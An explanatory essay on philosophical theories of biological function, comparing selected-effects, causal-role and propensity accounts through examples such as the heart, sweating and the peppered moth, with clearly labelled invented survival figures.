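# Propensity and goal-contribution theories of biological function

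## What a theory of function must explain, and the two standard answers

A biologist who says that the kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, or that a zebra's stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, is saying what a trait is for, not just what it does. In this literature, a trait is any part, feature or behaviour of an organism. The stock example is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping sound with every beat. Physiologists count only the pumping as its function, and a theory of function is primarily meant to explain why. Philosophers of science have disagreed about the explanation since at least 1959, when Carl Hempel discussed the heartbeat.

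Functions are hard to explain because a function claim describes something present in terms of a future effect, which may never occur. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, point out that most bees never use their stings, yet nobody doubts what a sting is for. When the effect does occur, it comes too late to have produced the trait, since a kidney must exist before it can filter anything. Artefacts are less puzzling because the maker of a nutcracker intended it to crack nuts, whereas biology has no maker whose intentions could explain a trait.

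### Four tests

Four tests help compare theories of function. Three appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Notions in Biology*, which describes them as canonical in the debate, but not as requirements everyone accepts.

A theory of function should first separate functions from accidental benefits. Noses help people see by holding up spectacles, but that is not their function. Heart sounds are useful to doctors, but making them is not a function of the heart.

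A theory should also allow a trait to have a function that it cannot perform. Garson's *Function and Teleology* gives the example of glomerulonephritis, in which the kidney's filtering units swell and the kidney filters badly. Doctors call this a malfunction, which makes sense only if filtering is still the kidney's function. Philosophers often describe function claims as "normative" for this reason. In a later paper, Garson uses the word to mean only that a trait with a function can fail to perform it, and he argues that much of biomedicine would be incoherent if traits could not fail in this way.

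A theory of function should also specify what function claims explain, and how. Someone who cites a function might be explaining why the trait exists or how the organism does something, such as deliver oxygen to its muscles.

The remaining test is whether a theory can account for change. A mutation may produce a trait that helps its first bearer, and a trait that once helped may stop helping. The cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has a rudimentary cyst where its ancestors had a working eye, and biologists regard the cyst as a vestige without a function, not as a broken eye. This case is awkward to reconcile with the requirement that a theory allow for malfunction. A diseased heart and the fish's cyst both fail to do what the corresponding ancestral organs did, but the theory should imply that the heart still has its function and the cyst has lost its own.

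### The selected-effects account

One standard answer explains function by history. It comes from a 1973 article by Larry Wright, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, says decisively reoriented the debate. Wright proposed that "the function of X is Z" means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a consequence of X's being there. Windscreen wipers fit this formula because they clear water and the manufacturer put them on the car for that reason.

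Some things that have no function also meet Wright's conditions. Christopher Boorse, a critic of Wright with a theory of his own, imagined a laboratory hose that springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical, which knocks out every scientist who comes to mend the hose. The leak is still there because it knocks out scientists, and knocking out scientists is a consequence of the leak, but nobody would call that its function.

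Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, writing from the 1980s on, avoided such cases by building selection into the definition. On the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured traits of its type in the past. The leak has no function because it never competed with other leaks that were worse at knocking people out. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives the condition in a form that also covers words, customs and tools. Roughly, an item has the "proper function" F if it is a copy of earlier items, if those items actually did F thanks in part to properties that the copy shares, and if the copy exists because they did F. (A further clause covers the products of devices that have functions themselves.)

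On this definition, the heart's function is to pump blood. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than those whose hearts pumped badly, and the offspring inherited genes for better hearts. That history is part of why hearts exist today. Ancestral hearts also thumped, but selection did not favour them for thumping, so thumping is not their function.

The account handles malfunction easily. A trait has its function because of its ancestry, even if its present condition prevents it from performing that function, as in a diseased heart. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling, which also depends on history. On this account, a trait's function also helps explain why the trait exists now. Striped zebras outbred stripeless ones because the stripes kept flies off, so deterring flies helps explain why zebras have stripes today. Garson claims only that past selection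 partly explains why a trait occurs in a population at some frequency above zero, so the trait need not be common.

This account makes function depend on history, and most objections to it start there. William Harvey announced in 1628 that the heart's function was to circulate the blood, more than two centuries before anyone had a theory of natural selection. If "function" means "selected effect", Harvey apparently meant something different by the word than modern biologists do. Neander replied that the account analyses only modern biological usage. Millikan replies more radically that she is offering a theoretical definition, like the chemists' identification of water with H₂O, rather than analysing what anybody has in mind. People talked about water long before they knew any chemistry. She accepts that if a chance collision of molecules produced an exact double of a living person, the thing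 in its chest that looked and behaved like a heart would have no function, just as fool's gold is not gold.

Her reply answers the Harvey objection only if past selection underlies what biologists call functions, and biologists' own practice gives some reason to doubt that it does. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a behaviour: what triggers it, how it develops in the individual, how it evolved, and what its survival value is. His scheme became standard in the study of animal behaviour. He used "function" for survival value and treated evolution as a separate question. Garson reports that biologists looking for a trait's function typically examine what the trait can do now and do not consult the fossil record.

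The selected-effects account also has mixed success with evolutionary change. It gives a beneficial mutation no function when it first appears, because selection has not yet had time to act on it. Vestiges pose the opposite problem. The cave fish's cyst would still have the function of seeing, because selection once favoured the eyes from which it evolved for that effect. Defenders usually answer by counting only recent selection. Paul Griffiths proposed that the recent period should be long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, a trait contributing nothing would be expected to have begun to waste away. This gives the right result for the cyst, but it makes function depend more on what the trait has been doing lately.

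### The causal-role account

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Cummins rejected the assumption that function claims explain why a trait is there. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small pump that single-celled organisms use to expel water. In fresh water it keeps them from bursting. Marine species face the reverse problem but have the vacuole too, and the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. Cummins argued that an organism has a vacuole because its inherited genetic plan specifies one, and that mutations alter the plan without regard to what the resulting structure does. Selection, on his view, can only weed out bad plans. He conceded that this may explain why kinds of organisms with vacuoles exist. Garson's version of the selected-effects account claims to explain only that sort of fact about populations, so the two sides disagree less about evolution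 than about what a function claim is supposed to explain.

For Cummins the question is how a system manages to do what it does. A factory can produce cars because each worker or machine on the line can do some simpler task, and because the line puts the tasks in the right order. A worker's function is whichever of the worker's many abilities figures in that explanation. This yields the causal-role account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a containing system that an investigator wants to explain. In Cummins's more exact form, part x has the function of doing F in system s, relative to an analysis A of the capacity of s to do G, if and only if

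1. x is capable of doing F in s, and
2. A appropriately and adequately explains how s can do G, in part by citing the capacity of x to do F.

For the heart, s is the circulatory system and G is the transport of food, oxygen and wastes. The heart's ability to pump helps explain that capacity, but its noise does not. This is why "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong, although Cummins allowed that it would sound quite natural in an analysis of some psychological effect of the heartbeat.

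Cummins saw that the definition might count too many things as functions, and he tested it on a hard case. The parts of the circulatory system all make sounds, the sounds combine into a "circulatory noise", and the heartbeat explains why that noise has a variable tempo. The definition therefore seems to imply that throbbing at various tempos is a function of the heart. Cummins replied that such an analysis has hardly any point. An analysis is useful when the parts have capacities that are simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, so that the organisation of the parts explains much of what the whole can do. In this case the parts' noises only combine into another noise, though he admitted that the difference between this analysis and a useful one is a matter of degree.

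That admission allows counterexamples from better-organised systems. Clouds contribute to the water cycle, which keeps the soil moist, so making rain is arguably the function of clouds. Millikan grants that clouds function *as* rain-makers within the cycle, but denies that they are *for* making rain. An investigator could equally well analyse how some part of the body contributes to disease or death. Critics therefore object that any effect would count as a function if somebody took an interest in it. Bigelow and Pargetter remark that a kidney would then have one function for the anatomist and another for the chef. This objection is somewhat unfair to Cummins, who also required the analysis to be correct and adequate. Garson defends him by arguing that he was describing a style of explanation, not trying to mark off a special class of systems. Even so, the definition does not specify which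 capacities of an organism biologists should analyse, and their claims about function do not seem to depend on anybody's choice.

Cummins's account handles malfunction less well. Condition 1 requires that the part be capable of doing F, so a heart too damaged to pump does not have the function of pumping. Cummins was content with this result. His account at least has clear implications for when a part's function changes, though whether the part helps the organism survive makes no difference. He wrote that if flying became a waste of energy for pigeons, enabling them to fly would still be a function of their wings. A penguin's wings have lost that function because penguins cannot fly.

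### Present contributions to a fixed end

Tinbergen used "function" to mean what a behaviour contributes to the animal's survival, regardless of the behaviour's history or whether anyone has analysed it. Neither account fits this use well. A third family of theories starts from this idea.

Philosophers call an account forward-looking if it fixes functions by a trait's present dispositions or contributions rather than by its history. Cummins's account is forward-looking in this sense, so Garson classes it with the others. In the third family, unlike in Cummins's account, the investigator does not choose the end to which the trait contributes. This family has two branches. On the propensity theory, a trait has a function when it gives its bearer a survival-enhancing propensity. On goal-contribution accounts, a trait's function is its contribution to a goal of the system that contains it. Boorse,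 the best-known defender of such an account, takes an organism's ultimate goals to be survival and reproduction, so the two branches agree on most cases involving organisms. But goal-contribution accounts take goals, not survival, as basic, and a thermostat or a guided missile can have a goal in the relevant sense without being alive.

On either version, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helps keep the animal alive now. Harvey could have discovered this function by experiment, and a beneficial mutation can have a function in the first animal that carries it. The cave fish's cyst has no function if it contributes nothing. The diseased heart remains a difficulty because it contributes nothing either. Much of the work on these theories seeks a standard, other than history, by which such a heart counts as malfunctioning.

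### Disposition, propensity and fitness

These theories rely mainly on three concepts. The first is disposition, a present property that we describe by mentioning an event that may never happen. Fragility is an example. To call a glass vase fragile is to say that it would break if someone struck or dropped it, and the vase is fragile even while it sits undisturbed on a shelf for a century. A disposition has a basis in how the thing is put together. If a blow breaks the vase, the blow and something in the structure of the glass together cause the breaking, and citing the vase's fragility indicates that it has some such structure.

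A propensity is a disposition that comes with a probability. A thin tumbler that falls on a carpet is more likely to break than a thick one, and this is true even if the thick one happens to break and the thin one doesn't.

Bigelow and Pargetter take fitness to be an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce in a given environment. They introduce this view through an old objection to Darwin, that "the survival of the fittest" explains nothing if the fittest organisms are by definition those that survive. The objection fails if fitness is a propensity. When lightning kills the swifter of two deer, the slower one survives without having been fitter. When swiftness does save a deer, its fitness helps to explain its survival, as fragility helps to explain a breakage. The definition includes the environment because an animal that is very fit in one climate may be unfit in another. Survival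 rates remain biologists' best evidence of fitness, but they can diverge from it, especially in small samples.

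## The propensity theory: function as a present disposition that aids survival

Bigelow and Pargetter model functions on fitness, and they reach this view by rejecting its rivals one at a time.

### The unused sting and the rival theories

The argument starts with a bee that never stings. Its sting has a function now, even though the stinging that defines the function never happens. When a bee does sting, the effect comes too late to explain why the bee has a sting. Functions therefore seem to have no place in causal explanation, yet biologists constantly use them to explain things.

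Eliminativists accept that conclusion. They hold that nature contains no functions, just as physics contains no final causes, and they expect talk of functions to fade away. On their view, traits have effects, and people pick out the ones that interest them. Bigelow and Pargetter cite Cummins's account as a theory of this sort. They reply that many effects that interest people are not functions, and that some functions interest nobody. People like the rainbows that mists make, but a physicist would reject as plainly false the claim that making rainbows is the function of mist. "The function of teeth is to pulp food" has the same form and is plainly true. The example is weaker against Cummins, since he too would deny mist a function unless it helped to explain some more complex capacity. Bigelow and Pargetter call the argument weighty but not conclusive. It gives a reason to look for a theory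 on which biologists' statements about functions can be taken literally.

Representational theories replace the future effect with an earlier idea of it, such as the intention of the person who made the nutcracker. For hearts this would require a creator who planned them, which Bigelow and Pargetter regard as a matter for theology. They argue that such theories have trouble even with artefacts. Toolmakers may copy a good hammer for generations without knowing why it is good, so the shape of its head may have the function of balancing it even though nobody ever had balance in mind. Such theories may also be circular, because many philosophers expect to explain how thoughts and plans represent things partly in terms of functions.

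That leaves the selected-effects account, which Bigelow and Pargetter treat as their main competitor. They object that it makes the existence of functions depend on the truth of Darwin's theory. On this account, hearts would have no function if Darwin's theory had turned out to be false, or if the world had begun by chance five minutes ago. Their other objection concerns explanation and rests on the parallel with fitness.

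### From past survival to a standing propensity

Bigelow and Pargetter think that selected-effects theorists make the same mistake about functions as people who define fitness by actual survival. If a trait has a function because it contributed to survival, its having that function cannot explain the contribution. This objection is only partly fair, because selected-effects theorists can still explain why zebras have stripes today. But they cannot say, as Bigelow and Pargetter want to, that the first striped zebras survived because their stripes had a function, since on the selected-effects account those stripes did not have one yet.

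The parallel assumes that fitness is a propensity, which some philosophers of biology deny. "Statisticalists" hold that fitness only summarises evolutionary outcomes and does not cause them. The debate is still open, though *Much Ado About ‘N’othing* argues that one of the main statisticalist objections, that fitness depends on population size, rests on a mathematical error.

Bigelow and Pargetter derive their own theory by taking a trait that selected-effects theorists would agree has a function, and asking what in its history confers that function. Sweating is one example. Ancestral animals sweated, sweating cooled them, and some survived as a result. The cooling must have happened fairly often when the animals were hot, and not just by luck. Bigelow and Pargetter would not credit a trait with a function if it had helped animals only by a series of different freak accidents. A long series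 of such accidents is very unlikely for any given trait, but there have been so many traits that it has probably happened to at least one.

A selected-effects theorist can agree, arguing that a run of flukes is not natural selection. But this reply supports Bigelow and Pargetter's view, because selection differs from a run of flukes in that the selected organisms had a better chance of surviving to begin with.

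1. On the selected-effects account, sweating has the function of cooling because it helped ancestral animals to survive by cooling them.
2. Those benefits were more than luck because sweating gave each animal a standing propensity that raised its chance of survival.
3. Each animal had this propensity before it first benefited from it.
4. So whatever gives sweating its function was there from the start, and sweating had the function all along.

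The last step, where Bigelow and Pargetter suggest that a propensity is enough for a function, is the weakest. One could accept the other three steps and still hold that a function requires both a propensity and a history of selection for it. Hundertmark and van den Bos (2024) defend such a view in *Biological functions and dysfunctions*, arguing that functions are selected dispositions. The derivation does not refute this view, because it shows only that ordinary cases of selection involve a propensity.

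They define a trait as having a biological function just when it gives a creature that has it a survival-enhancing propensity. They require the propensity to enhance survival in the creature's natural habitat, a notion they leave vague and their critics dispute.

As it stands, the definition specifies when a trait has a function but not which of its effects is the function. The obvious addition is that the function is the effect by which the trait improves the chance of survival. On this account, pumping is the heart's function because an animal would survive just as well if its heart pumped silently, but not if it thumped without pumping.

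### What a function requires and what it explains

Garson notes in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that a disposition involves a structure, an environment and a behaviour. Salt, for example, has a molecular structure that makes it dissolve in water. For a function, the structure is the trait in its place in the body, the environment is the natural habitat, and the "behaviour" is the boost to the organism's fitness. To ascribe a function is to say that a trait with this structure *would* improve its bearer's chances in that habitat, which can be true even if the bearer never gets the benefit.

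On the propensity theory, a trait can have a function even if it never helps the animal survive. The occasion to use it may never arise, as with the bee that meets no enemy. The trait may also work and the animal still die. A gazelle's legs have the function of carrying it away from predators even on the day a cheetah catches it. Or the animal may never live in its natural habitat. A polar bear born in a tropical zoo has thick fur that does not help it survive there and may well make survival less likely. The fur still has the function of keeping the bear warm, because it would help the bear survive in the Arctic.

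A propensity also differs from a record of success. Bigelow and Pargetter say this is the main difference between their theory and those of Boorse and the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, which rely on what is statistically normal within a class of organisms. On those theories, a trait has a function if it helps creatures of the relevant kind survive often enough. Bigelow and Pargetter treat such frequencies as evidence of a propensity, just as survival rates are evidence of fitness, but not as the propensity itself. In a run of cool summers, animals that sweat might survive no more often than animals that cannot, but sweating would still have its function. Garson says that on the propensity theory a trait needs no track record. If a trait has none, a biologist would have to find its function another way, such as by studying its structure or testing it in experiments.

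When sweating saves an animal, the causes are physical: the glands, the water on the skin and the heat that evaporation removes. Bigelow and Pargetter accept this. They say that the creature's structure and its relation to the environment together cause its survival, and that a function depends on this basis as fragility depends on the structure of glass. Yet they also say the main theoretical advantage of their view is that a propensity can play a causal role in explanation, whereas a historical origin by itself cannot play much of one. This claim is in tension with a paper Pargetter co-wrote five years earlier. In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argued that every disposition has a causal basis, that the basis is distinct from the disposition, and that dispositions themselves are causally impotent.

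The two positions are compatible if a function explains survival by indicating that a suitable cause is present, without being that cause itself. Such explanations can still be informative. Mitchell points out in *Function, Fitness and Disposition* that fragility can explain why chicken eggs break when dropped and marble eggs do not, without specifying any molecular structure. But on this reading the propensity theory has less of an advantage over history than it first appears, since a history of selection also gives information about causes. The two kinds of information explain different things, and Mitchell objects that a propensity explains how a trait's bearers fare, not why the trait is there.

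### Parts within parts

Most organs do not keep an animal alive by themselves. Lungs are useless if the heart has stopped, because the oxygen they take in does not reach the rest of the body. Bigelow and Pargetter want to say that healthy lungs in a patient whose heart is failing are still performing their function, so they give organs a natural habitat too, which is the rest of a healthy body of the kind usual for the species. The natural habitat of a cell is the rest of a healthy organ. The lungs have their function because they would help the patient to survive if the heart were working as it does in healthy people.

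Parts at each level of an organism can then have functions. The circulatory system has a function because it improves the animal's chance of survival in its natural habitat. The heart has a function because it contributes to the working of the circulatory system, provided the other systems are working normally. A valve contributes to the working of the heart, and a cell to the working of the valve. Only the circulatory system's function is defined directly in terms of survival, since each smaller part need only contribute to the system that contains it.

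The propensity theory resembles Cummins's analysis of a factory into simpler and simpler tasks, but its chain of contributions must end in survival, so the analysis can't start from an arbitrarily chosen capacity. A part of the body that helps a tumour grow, for example, gets no function from doing so.

Bertrand (2011), in *Proper environment and the SEP account of biological function* (SEP stands for "survival enhancing propensity"), repeats Alvin Plantinga's charge that the theory is circular because of its proviso that everything else works normally. The theory defines the function of the lungs by reference to a body whose organs are functioning properly, but proper functioning is what it was meant to define. Replacing "healthy" with "usual for the species" could avoid the circularity. But then the function of the lungs would depend partly on the usual state of hearts, and Bigelow and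 Pargetter would be relying on the statistical norms they hoped to treat merely as evidence.

They also suggest that the hierarchy may continue upwards, so that a microscopic organism has a function in a pond, the pond in a forest, and the forest in the biosphere. This stretches the definition, since it is unclear what it would mean for a pond to survive. Dussault and Bouchard (2017), in *A persistence enhancing propensity account of ecological function to explain ecosystem evolution*, adapt the theory for ecologists by replacing survival with persistence.

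### How much help counts as enhancement?

Bigelow and Pargetter say that someone will eventually have to define "survival-enhancing" in terms of probability. They mention two options but do not choose between them: raising the chance of survival above some threshold, or raising it significantly above what it would otherwise have been. The choice considerably affects which traits have functions.

Let S be the creature's survival over some period, T the trait and H the natural habitat. The trait's contribution is then

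Δ = P(S | T, H) − P(S | no T, H),

the probability of survival with the trait minus the probability without it. The comparison should be between creatures that are alike in every other way, apart from what follows from having or lacking T. Otherwise a useless trait could get a positive score because it tends to occur together with a useful one. Bigelow and Pargetter mention linked traits of this kind and deny that they have functions.

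Suppose, as an invented example, an animal has a 40 per cent chance of meeting severe heat in a given year.

| Conditions during the year | Probability of these conditions | Probability of survival with sweating | Probability of survival without sweating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe heat | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| No severe heat | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Whole year | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The figures for the whole year are weighted averages. With sweating, the animal's chance of survival is 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.88, so sweating adds 0.88 − 0.78 = 0.10. This increase comes entirely from the hot years, in which sweating adds 0.25, but an animal that happens to live through a cool year began it with the same propensity.

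On the threshold reading, a trait enhances survival if it raises the probability of survival from below some fixed level to above it. Sweating qualifies if the threshold is 0.80 but not if it is 0.75, because the animal would have exceeded 0.75 without sweating. Suppose that predators move in and halve every probability of survival in the table. Sweating then raises the animal's chance from 0.39 to 0.44, still far below 0.80, so it has lost its function even though it cools the animal as well as before. Whether sweating has a function should not depend so heavily on how dangerous the rest of the animal's life is. The problem is worse for species in which nearly all the young die, because a threshold suited to large mammals would leave the traits of a newly hatched cod without functions.

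The difference reading avoids this. Sweating still adds 0.05 after the predators arrive, and its proportional benefit is unchanged because both probabilities have halved. But this reading needs a rule about small differences. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) take up the philosopher Peter McLaughlin's objection that, for any effect of any trait, one can imagine a situation in which that effect would help its bearer survive. Each trait would then have an indefinitely long list of functions.

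As stated, the objection is too quick, because what we can imagine an animal doing may not be something it has a propensity to do. The formula weights the situations that occur in the natural habitat by how likely they are, so a merely imaginable situation has hardly any weight. Real but very rare situations are harder to dismiss. Suppose that dried sweat leaves salt on the skin, that the salt repels a certain parasite, that one animal in 100,000 meets the parasite, and that the salt then raises its chance of survival by 0.5. The contribution is only 0.000005, but if any positive difference is enough, repelling this parasite is a function of sweating.

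Bigelow and Pargetter could exclude the case by requiring a *significant* difference, but they do not say how large that is. A minimum of 0.01 would exclude the parasite, but it would also deny functions to some adaptations, because selection in a large population can spread traits whose advantage is well below one per cent. It may be better to let functions vary in importance with the size of Δ, and to accept that biologists seldom mention the tiny ones.

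Much also depends on the word "survival" in the formula. Large male primates win fights for mates, which, as Mitchell notes, usually affects their access to females more than their survival. The bee's sting is a difficult example for the theory because a honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies. Her sting protects the colony but hardly improves her own chances of survival. Bigelow and Pargetter include reproductive advantage when they describe fitness, so they could replace the probability of survival with the expected number of offspring. This would account for the primates, but the worker bee seldom has offspring, so her sting would require a measure that also counts benefits to her relatives.

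### New traits and traits that no longer help

In most cases the propensity theory and the selected-effects account assign a trait the same function, because traits that helped in the past usually still help. Bigelow and Pargetter identify two kinds of case in which the two theories give different results.

The propensity theory and the selected-effects account disagree about the first appearance of a useful trait. Garson gives the example of a mutation that makes a flour beetle resistant to a pesticide. On the propensity theory, the mutated gene immediately has the function of protecting the beetle. The beetle may still die before it breeds, but if it survives, it may do so because the gene has this function. On the selected-effects account, the gene has no function yet. Bigelow and Pargetter find the propensity theory's description more natural in most such cases. Garson does not, and regards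 a new trait's benefit as a lucky accident.

Garson seems to have a different kind of accident in mind from Bigelow and Pargetter. The mutation certainly occurred by luck in a beetle that had a use for it, but the beetle's survival of the spray is not luck, since it and any other beetle with the same gene would survive the next spraying too. Bigelow and Pargetter set out to exclude accidents in which a trait helps once and has no tendency to help again. Garson has the better case if what matters is how the trait came to be useful, but then a new gene's ability to protect later beetles is irrelevant to whether it has a function, which is hard to accept.

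A trait can also become useful without changing, because its environment changes. Bigelow and Pargetter say it then acquires a function. They think this is generally the right result, though they admit it seems wrong for the sound of the heartbeat, which began to save lives once doctors learned to listen to it.

The other kind of disagreement concerns traits that used to aid survival and no longer do. Ostriches have wings partly because their remote ancestors flew. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, treats the wings' loss of their flight function as an unsolved problem for theories that explain functions by history, since past flight is still among the causes of the wings' existence. The propensity theory avoids this problem. Since an ostrich's wings give it no propensity to survive by flying, flight is not their function. If they now help it survive in some other way, that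 is their function.

Selected-effects theorists who count only recent selection get the same result for the ostrich, but usually later, since a trait can stop helping well before the selection for it stops counting as recent. On the older version of their account, the trait keeps its function indefinitely. Bigelow and Pargetter grant that people sometimes talk this way, saying that a trait's function is to do something that has unfortunately become harmful. But they think that saying "its function *was* to do that" conveys everything important.

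Their own theory also has a built-in delay. When the environment changes suddenly, they still count the old environment as the natural habitat for a while, so a trait that has just become useless keeps its function and the two theories agree. For example, if the ice melts, a polar bear's fur still has a function during this period because of what it would do on ice. The length of the period is vague.

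### Artefacts

Bigelow and Pargetter are attracted to a theory that covers artefacts as well as organisms, though they could have limited theirs to organisms and left artefacts to the representational theory. On the more general theory, a thing has a function when it has a propensity for *selection* because of some effect it has. For organisms, function is still tied to survival, since natural selection is likely to favour a trait that improves survival in the natural habitat. For artefacts, people do the selecting. A nutcracker has the function of cracking nuts because people who want nuts cracked are likely to choose it for that.

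On this theory, an object's function still depends on the ideas of whoever now chooses or keeps it, who need not be its inventor. Somebody who uses a brick as a doorstop gives it the function of holding the door open, whatever the brickmaker intended. The shape of the hammer's head also has a function, because users are likely to prefer a balanced hammer even if they cannot say what makes it better.

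The general theory is not quite equivalent to the biological definition, because selection needs alternatives, and a trait can help every member of a species to survive when no rival version exists. Bigelow and Pargetter could answer that the trait *would* be selected if there were a rival, just as they hold that an organism can be fit without any struggle for existence. For artefacts, the theory also makes function depend on demand. A working typewriter would lose the function of typing if nobody were disposed to choose one for that purpose. Some people will find this as natural as saying that an ostrich's wings are no longer for flying, and others will insist that a typewriter is for typing whether anyone wants it or not. Bigelow and Pargetter do not press the point, and they expect "the dull thud of conflicting intuitions" to end arguments about how far one theory should cover both organisms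 and artefacts.

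## Which environment and which alternative the benefit is measured against

The propensity theory compares an animal's chance of survival with a trait and its chance without it, in the animal's natural habitat. Anyone applying the theory has to choose which surroundings to use and what the animal would have instead of the trait. The peppered moth shows how much depends on these choices. It rests on tree trunks by day, where birds hunt it by sight. Most English peppered moths used to be pale with dark speckles, which made them hard to see on clean, lichen-covered bark. In the nineteenth century, factory smoke blackened many woods and a dark form spread, then became rare again once the air improved. The survival rates below are invented, and so is the plain white moth, which has no dark pigment.

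| Wings | Survival in a sooty wood | Survival in a clean wood |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Pale with speckles | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Plain white | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Compared with speckled wings, dark wings add 0.20 to a moth's chance of survival in the sooty wood and subtract 0.20 in the clean one. "Dark wings aid survival" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the wood. Such a claim must also specify the alternative, because in the sooty wood speckled wings add 0.10 compared with plain white ones but subtract 0.20 compared with dark ones.

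Once the wood and the rival are fixed, the answer depends on how many moths the birds eat, so this relativity does not make functions a matter of opinion. In *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, Weber makes a similar point about goals, arguing that a function claim becomes true or false once someone specifies a goal state, such as survival. He is arguing against John Searle's view that functions exist because people value life.

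### Does the natural habitat bring history back in?

Bigelow and Pargetter take the relevant environment to be a creature's natural habitat. They admit that people may disagree about what that habitat is, and that the notion is unclear for domestic animals. They reply that many useful scientific concepts contain a variable of this sort.

Suppose that soot blackens a wood within a year. The old surroundings still count as the natural habitat for a while after a sudden change, so speckled wings still have the function of concealing the moth, even though birds now find speckled moths easily. Dark wings do not have that function yet, even though dark moths now survive best. This fits badly with Bigelow and Pargetter's own claim that a useless structure acquires a function when a change in the environment makes it useful. It also weakens their case against the selected-effects account. They wanted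 to say that a new trait spreads because it has a function, but in the first sooty years the dark moths would be spreading before their wings had one.

The delay raises a more general objection, which Griffiths, in *In what sense does 'nothing make sense'*, reports as a common response to forward-looking views like his own. The objection is that "natural habitat" can only mean the habitat in which the organism's ancestors lived, so forward-looking views do not really differ from backward-looking ones.

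That conclusion is too strong, because a theory can use history to identify the relevant surroundings without using it to identify which effect is the function. Although both theories now refer to the past, they still disagree about the first dark moth in a wood whose bark has always been dark. On the propensity theory, its dark wings have the function of concealing it, because they would conceal it in its ancestors' habitat. On the selected-effects account, they have no function yet, because selection has not yet acted on them.

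But Bigelow and Pargetter cannot comfortably accept even this much history. They object to the selected-effects account partly because it implies that hearts would have no functions in a world that began by chance five minutes ago. Creatures in such a world would have no ancestral habitat either. To keep the objection, Bigelow and Pargetter would have to define the natural habitat by the present, perhaps as the surroundings in which most creatures of the kind now live. Speckled wings would then lose their function as soon as the soot fell, which seems acceptable. But polar bears' fur would also lose the function of keeping them warm if the last polar bears all lived in tropical zoos, which is harder to accept.

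Griffiths rejects the premise that the relevant habitat must be the historical one. Invasion biologists study organisms that thrive where they did not evolve, such as the cane toads introduced to Australia. They explain how the toads survive there and seem to have no special trouble telling which of the toads' activities count as biological functioning.

He still has to explain why biologists learn more from a lion on the savannah than from one in a cage, and he gives two reasons. The first is that organisms often work badly in new surroundings, and it is usually more interesting to learn how a mechanism achieves something impressive than how it barely copes. The second is that biologists often want to know how a trait evolved, and its effects in the old surroundings are better evidence of that. On this view, the historical habitat matters because of what biologists want to find out, but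 it is not part of what "function" means.

This is the best reply to the objection, but it does not settle which surroundings make a function claim true. A biologist's reasons for preferring the savannah do not determine whether a caged lion's claws have the function of catching prey. If the choice of surroundings depends on the biologist's question, the biologist should specify them when making a function claim.

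### Walsh: functions relative to a selective regime

Denis Walsh proposed a definition of this kind in 1996, which Nanay quotes and criticises in *A Modal Theory of Function* (2010). Walsh defines each function relative to a selective regime R, which is everything in a trait's environment that could affect the fitness of individuals with the trait. This includes other organisms, and social, developmental and physiological conditions as well as the physical surroundings. A trait of type X has the function of doing *m* with respect to R if and only if X's doing *m* contributes positively and significantly to the average fitness, with respect to R, of the individuals that have X.

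The regime can be past or present. Suppose a dark moth lives in a wood where the bark was sooty in 1900 but is now clean. Its wings have the function of concealing moths from birds with respect to the regime of 1900, but not with respect to today's. The first fact helps explain why the wood once had so many dark moths, and the second helps explain how today's dark moths are faring. Walsh's account can therefore accommodate both historical and present functions. It also removes Bigelow and Pargetter's delay, since dark wings have a function with respect to the sooty regime from its first year.

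A regime also needs boundaries. Suppose the moths fly freely across a district in which 70 per cent of the woods are sooty. On the invented figures, a dark moth's average chance of survival is 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.44, and a speckled moth's is 0.36. If only 30 per cent of the woods are sooty, the dark moth's chance is 0.36 and the speckled moth's is 0.44. Dark wings could then have a function with respect to a single sooty wood but not with respect to the whole district.

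Walsh can accept both of these statements too, but the main difficulty with his account is that it is so permissive. Almost any trait has some function with respect to some regime, and the definition does not specify which regime biologists have in mind when they say that the heart's function is to pump blood. This matters most when a biologist wants to say that something has gone wrong. With respect to the old regime of clean bark, the wings of a speckled moth on sooty bark fail to perform their function. Yet it would be odd to call the wings defective, because only the bark has changed.

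One could avoid this result by defining malfunction without reference to an environment. In *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) hold that a part malfunctions only if damage, disease or breakdown makes it incapable of performing its function. A broody hen that tries to hatch a golf ball is making a mistake, but nothing in her is malfunctioning, because hens cannot tell a golf ball from an egg. Garson agrees that malfunction is a constitutional inability, but he judges it by the environment in which selection favoured the trait. The speckled moth is not malfunctioning by either standard, because its wings are undamaged and would still conceal it on clean bark. But Oderberg and colleagues' definition relies on some theory of function to specify what a part's function is, so a forward-looking theory still has to state the surroundings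 in which a trait's effects count as its functions.

### Without the trait, or with a rival?

The propensity formula also requires the animal's chance of survival *without* the trait. This is easy to imagine for sweating, since some animals do not sweat. It is less clear for dark wings, because a moth without them must have wings of some other colour, and the result depends on which colour. Paired organs raise a different problem. People who donate a kidney generally stay healthy, so each kidney looks almost useless when having two is compared with having one, although the pair is indispensable when the comparison is with having none.

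Counterfactual theories define a trait's function by what would happen without the trait. Critics object that these theories leave open what the trait should be compared with, which they call the problem of the indeterminate reference situation. In *Four notions of biological function*, Wouters (2003) argues that the problem disappears once biologists distinguish two things they call functions. An item's biological role is its contribution to a complex activity or capacity of the organism, while biological advantage is the value to the organism of the item having one character rather than another. Griffiths quotes a later definition by Wouters, on which a trait's advantage is its influence on an organism's life chances "as compared to other traits that might replace it".

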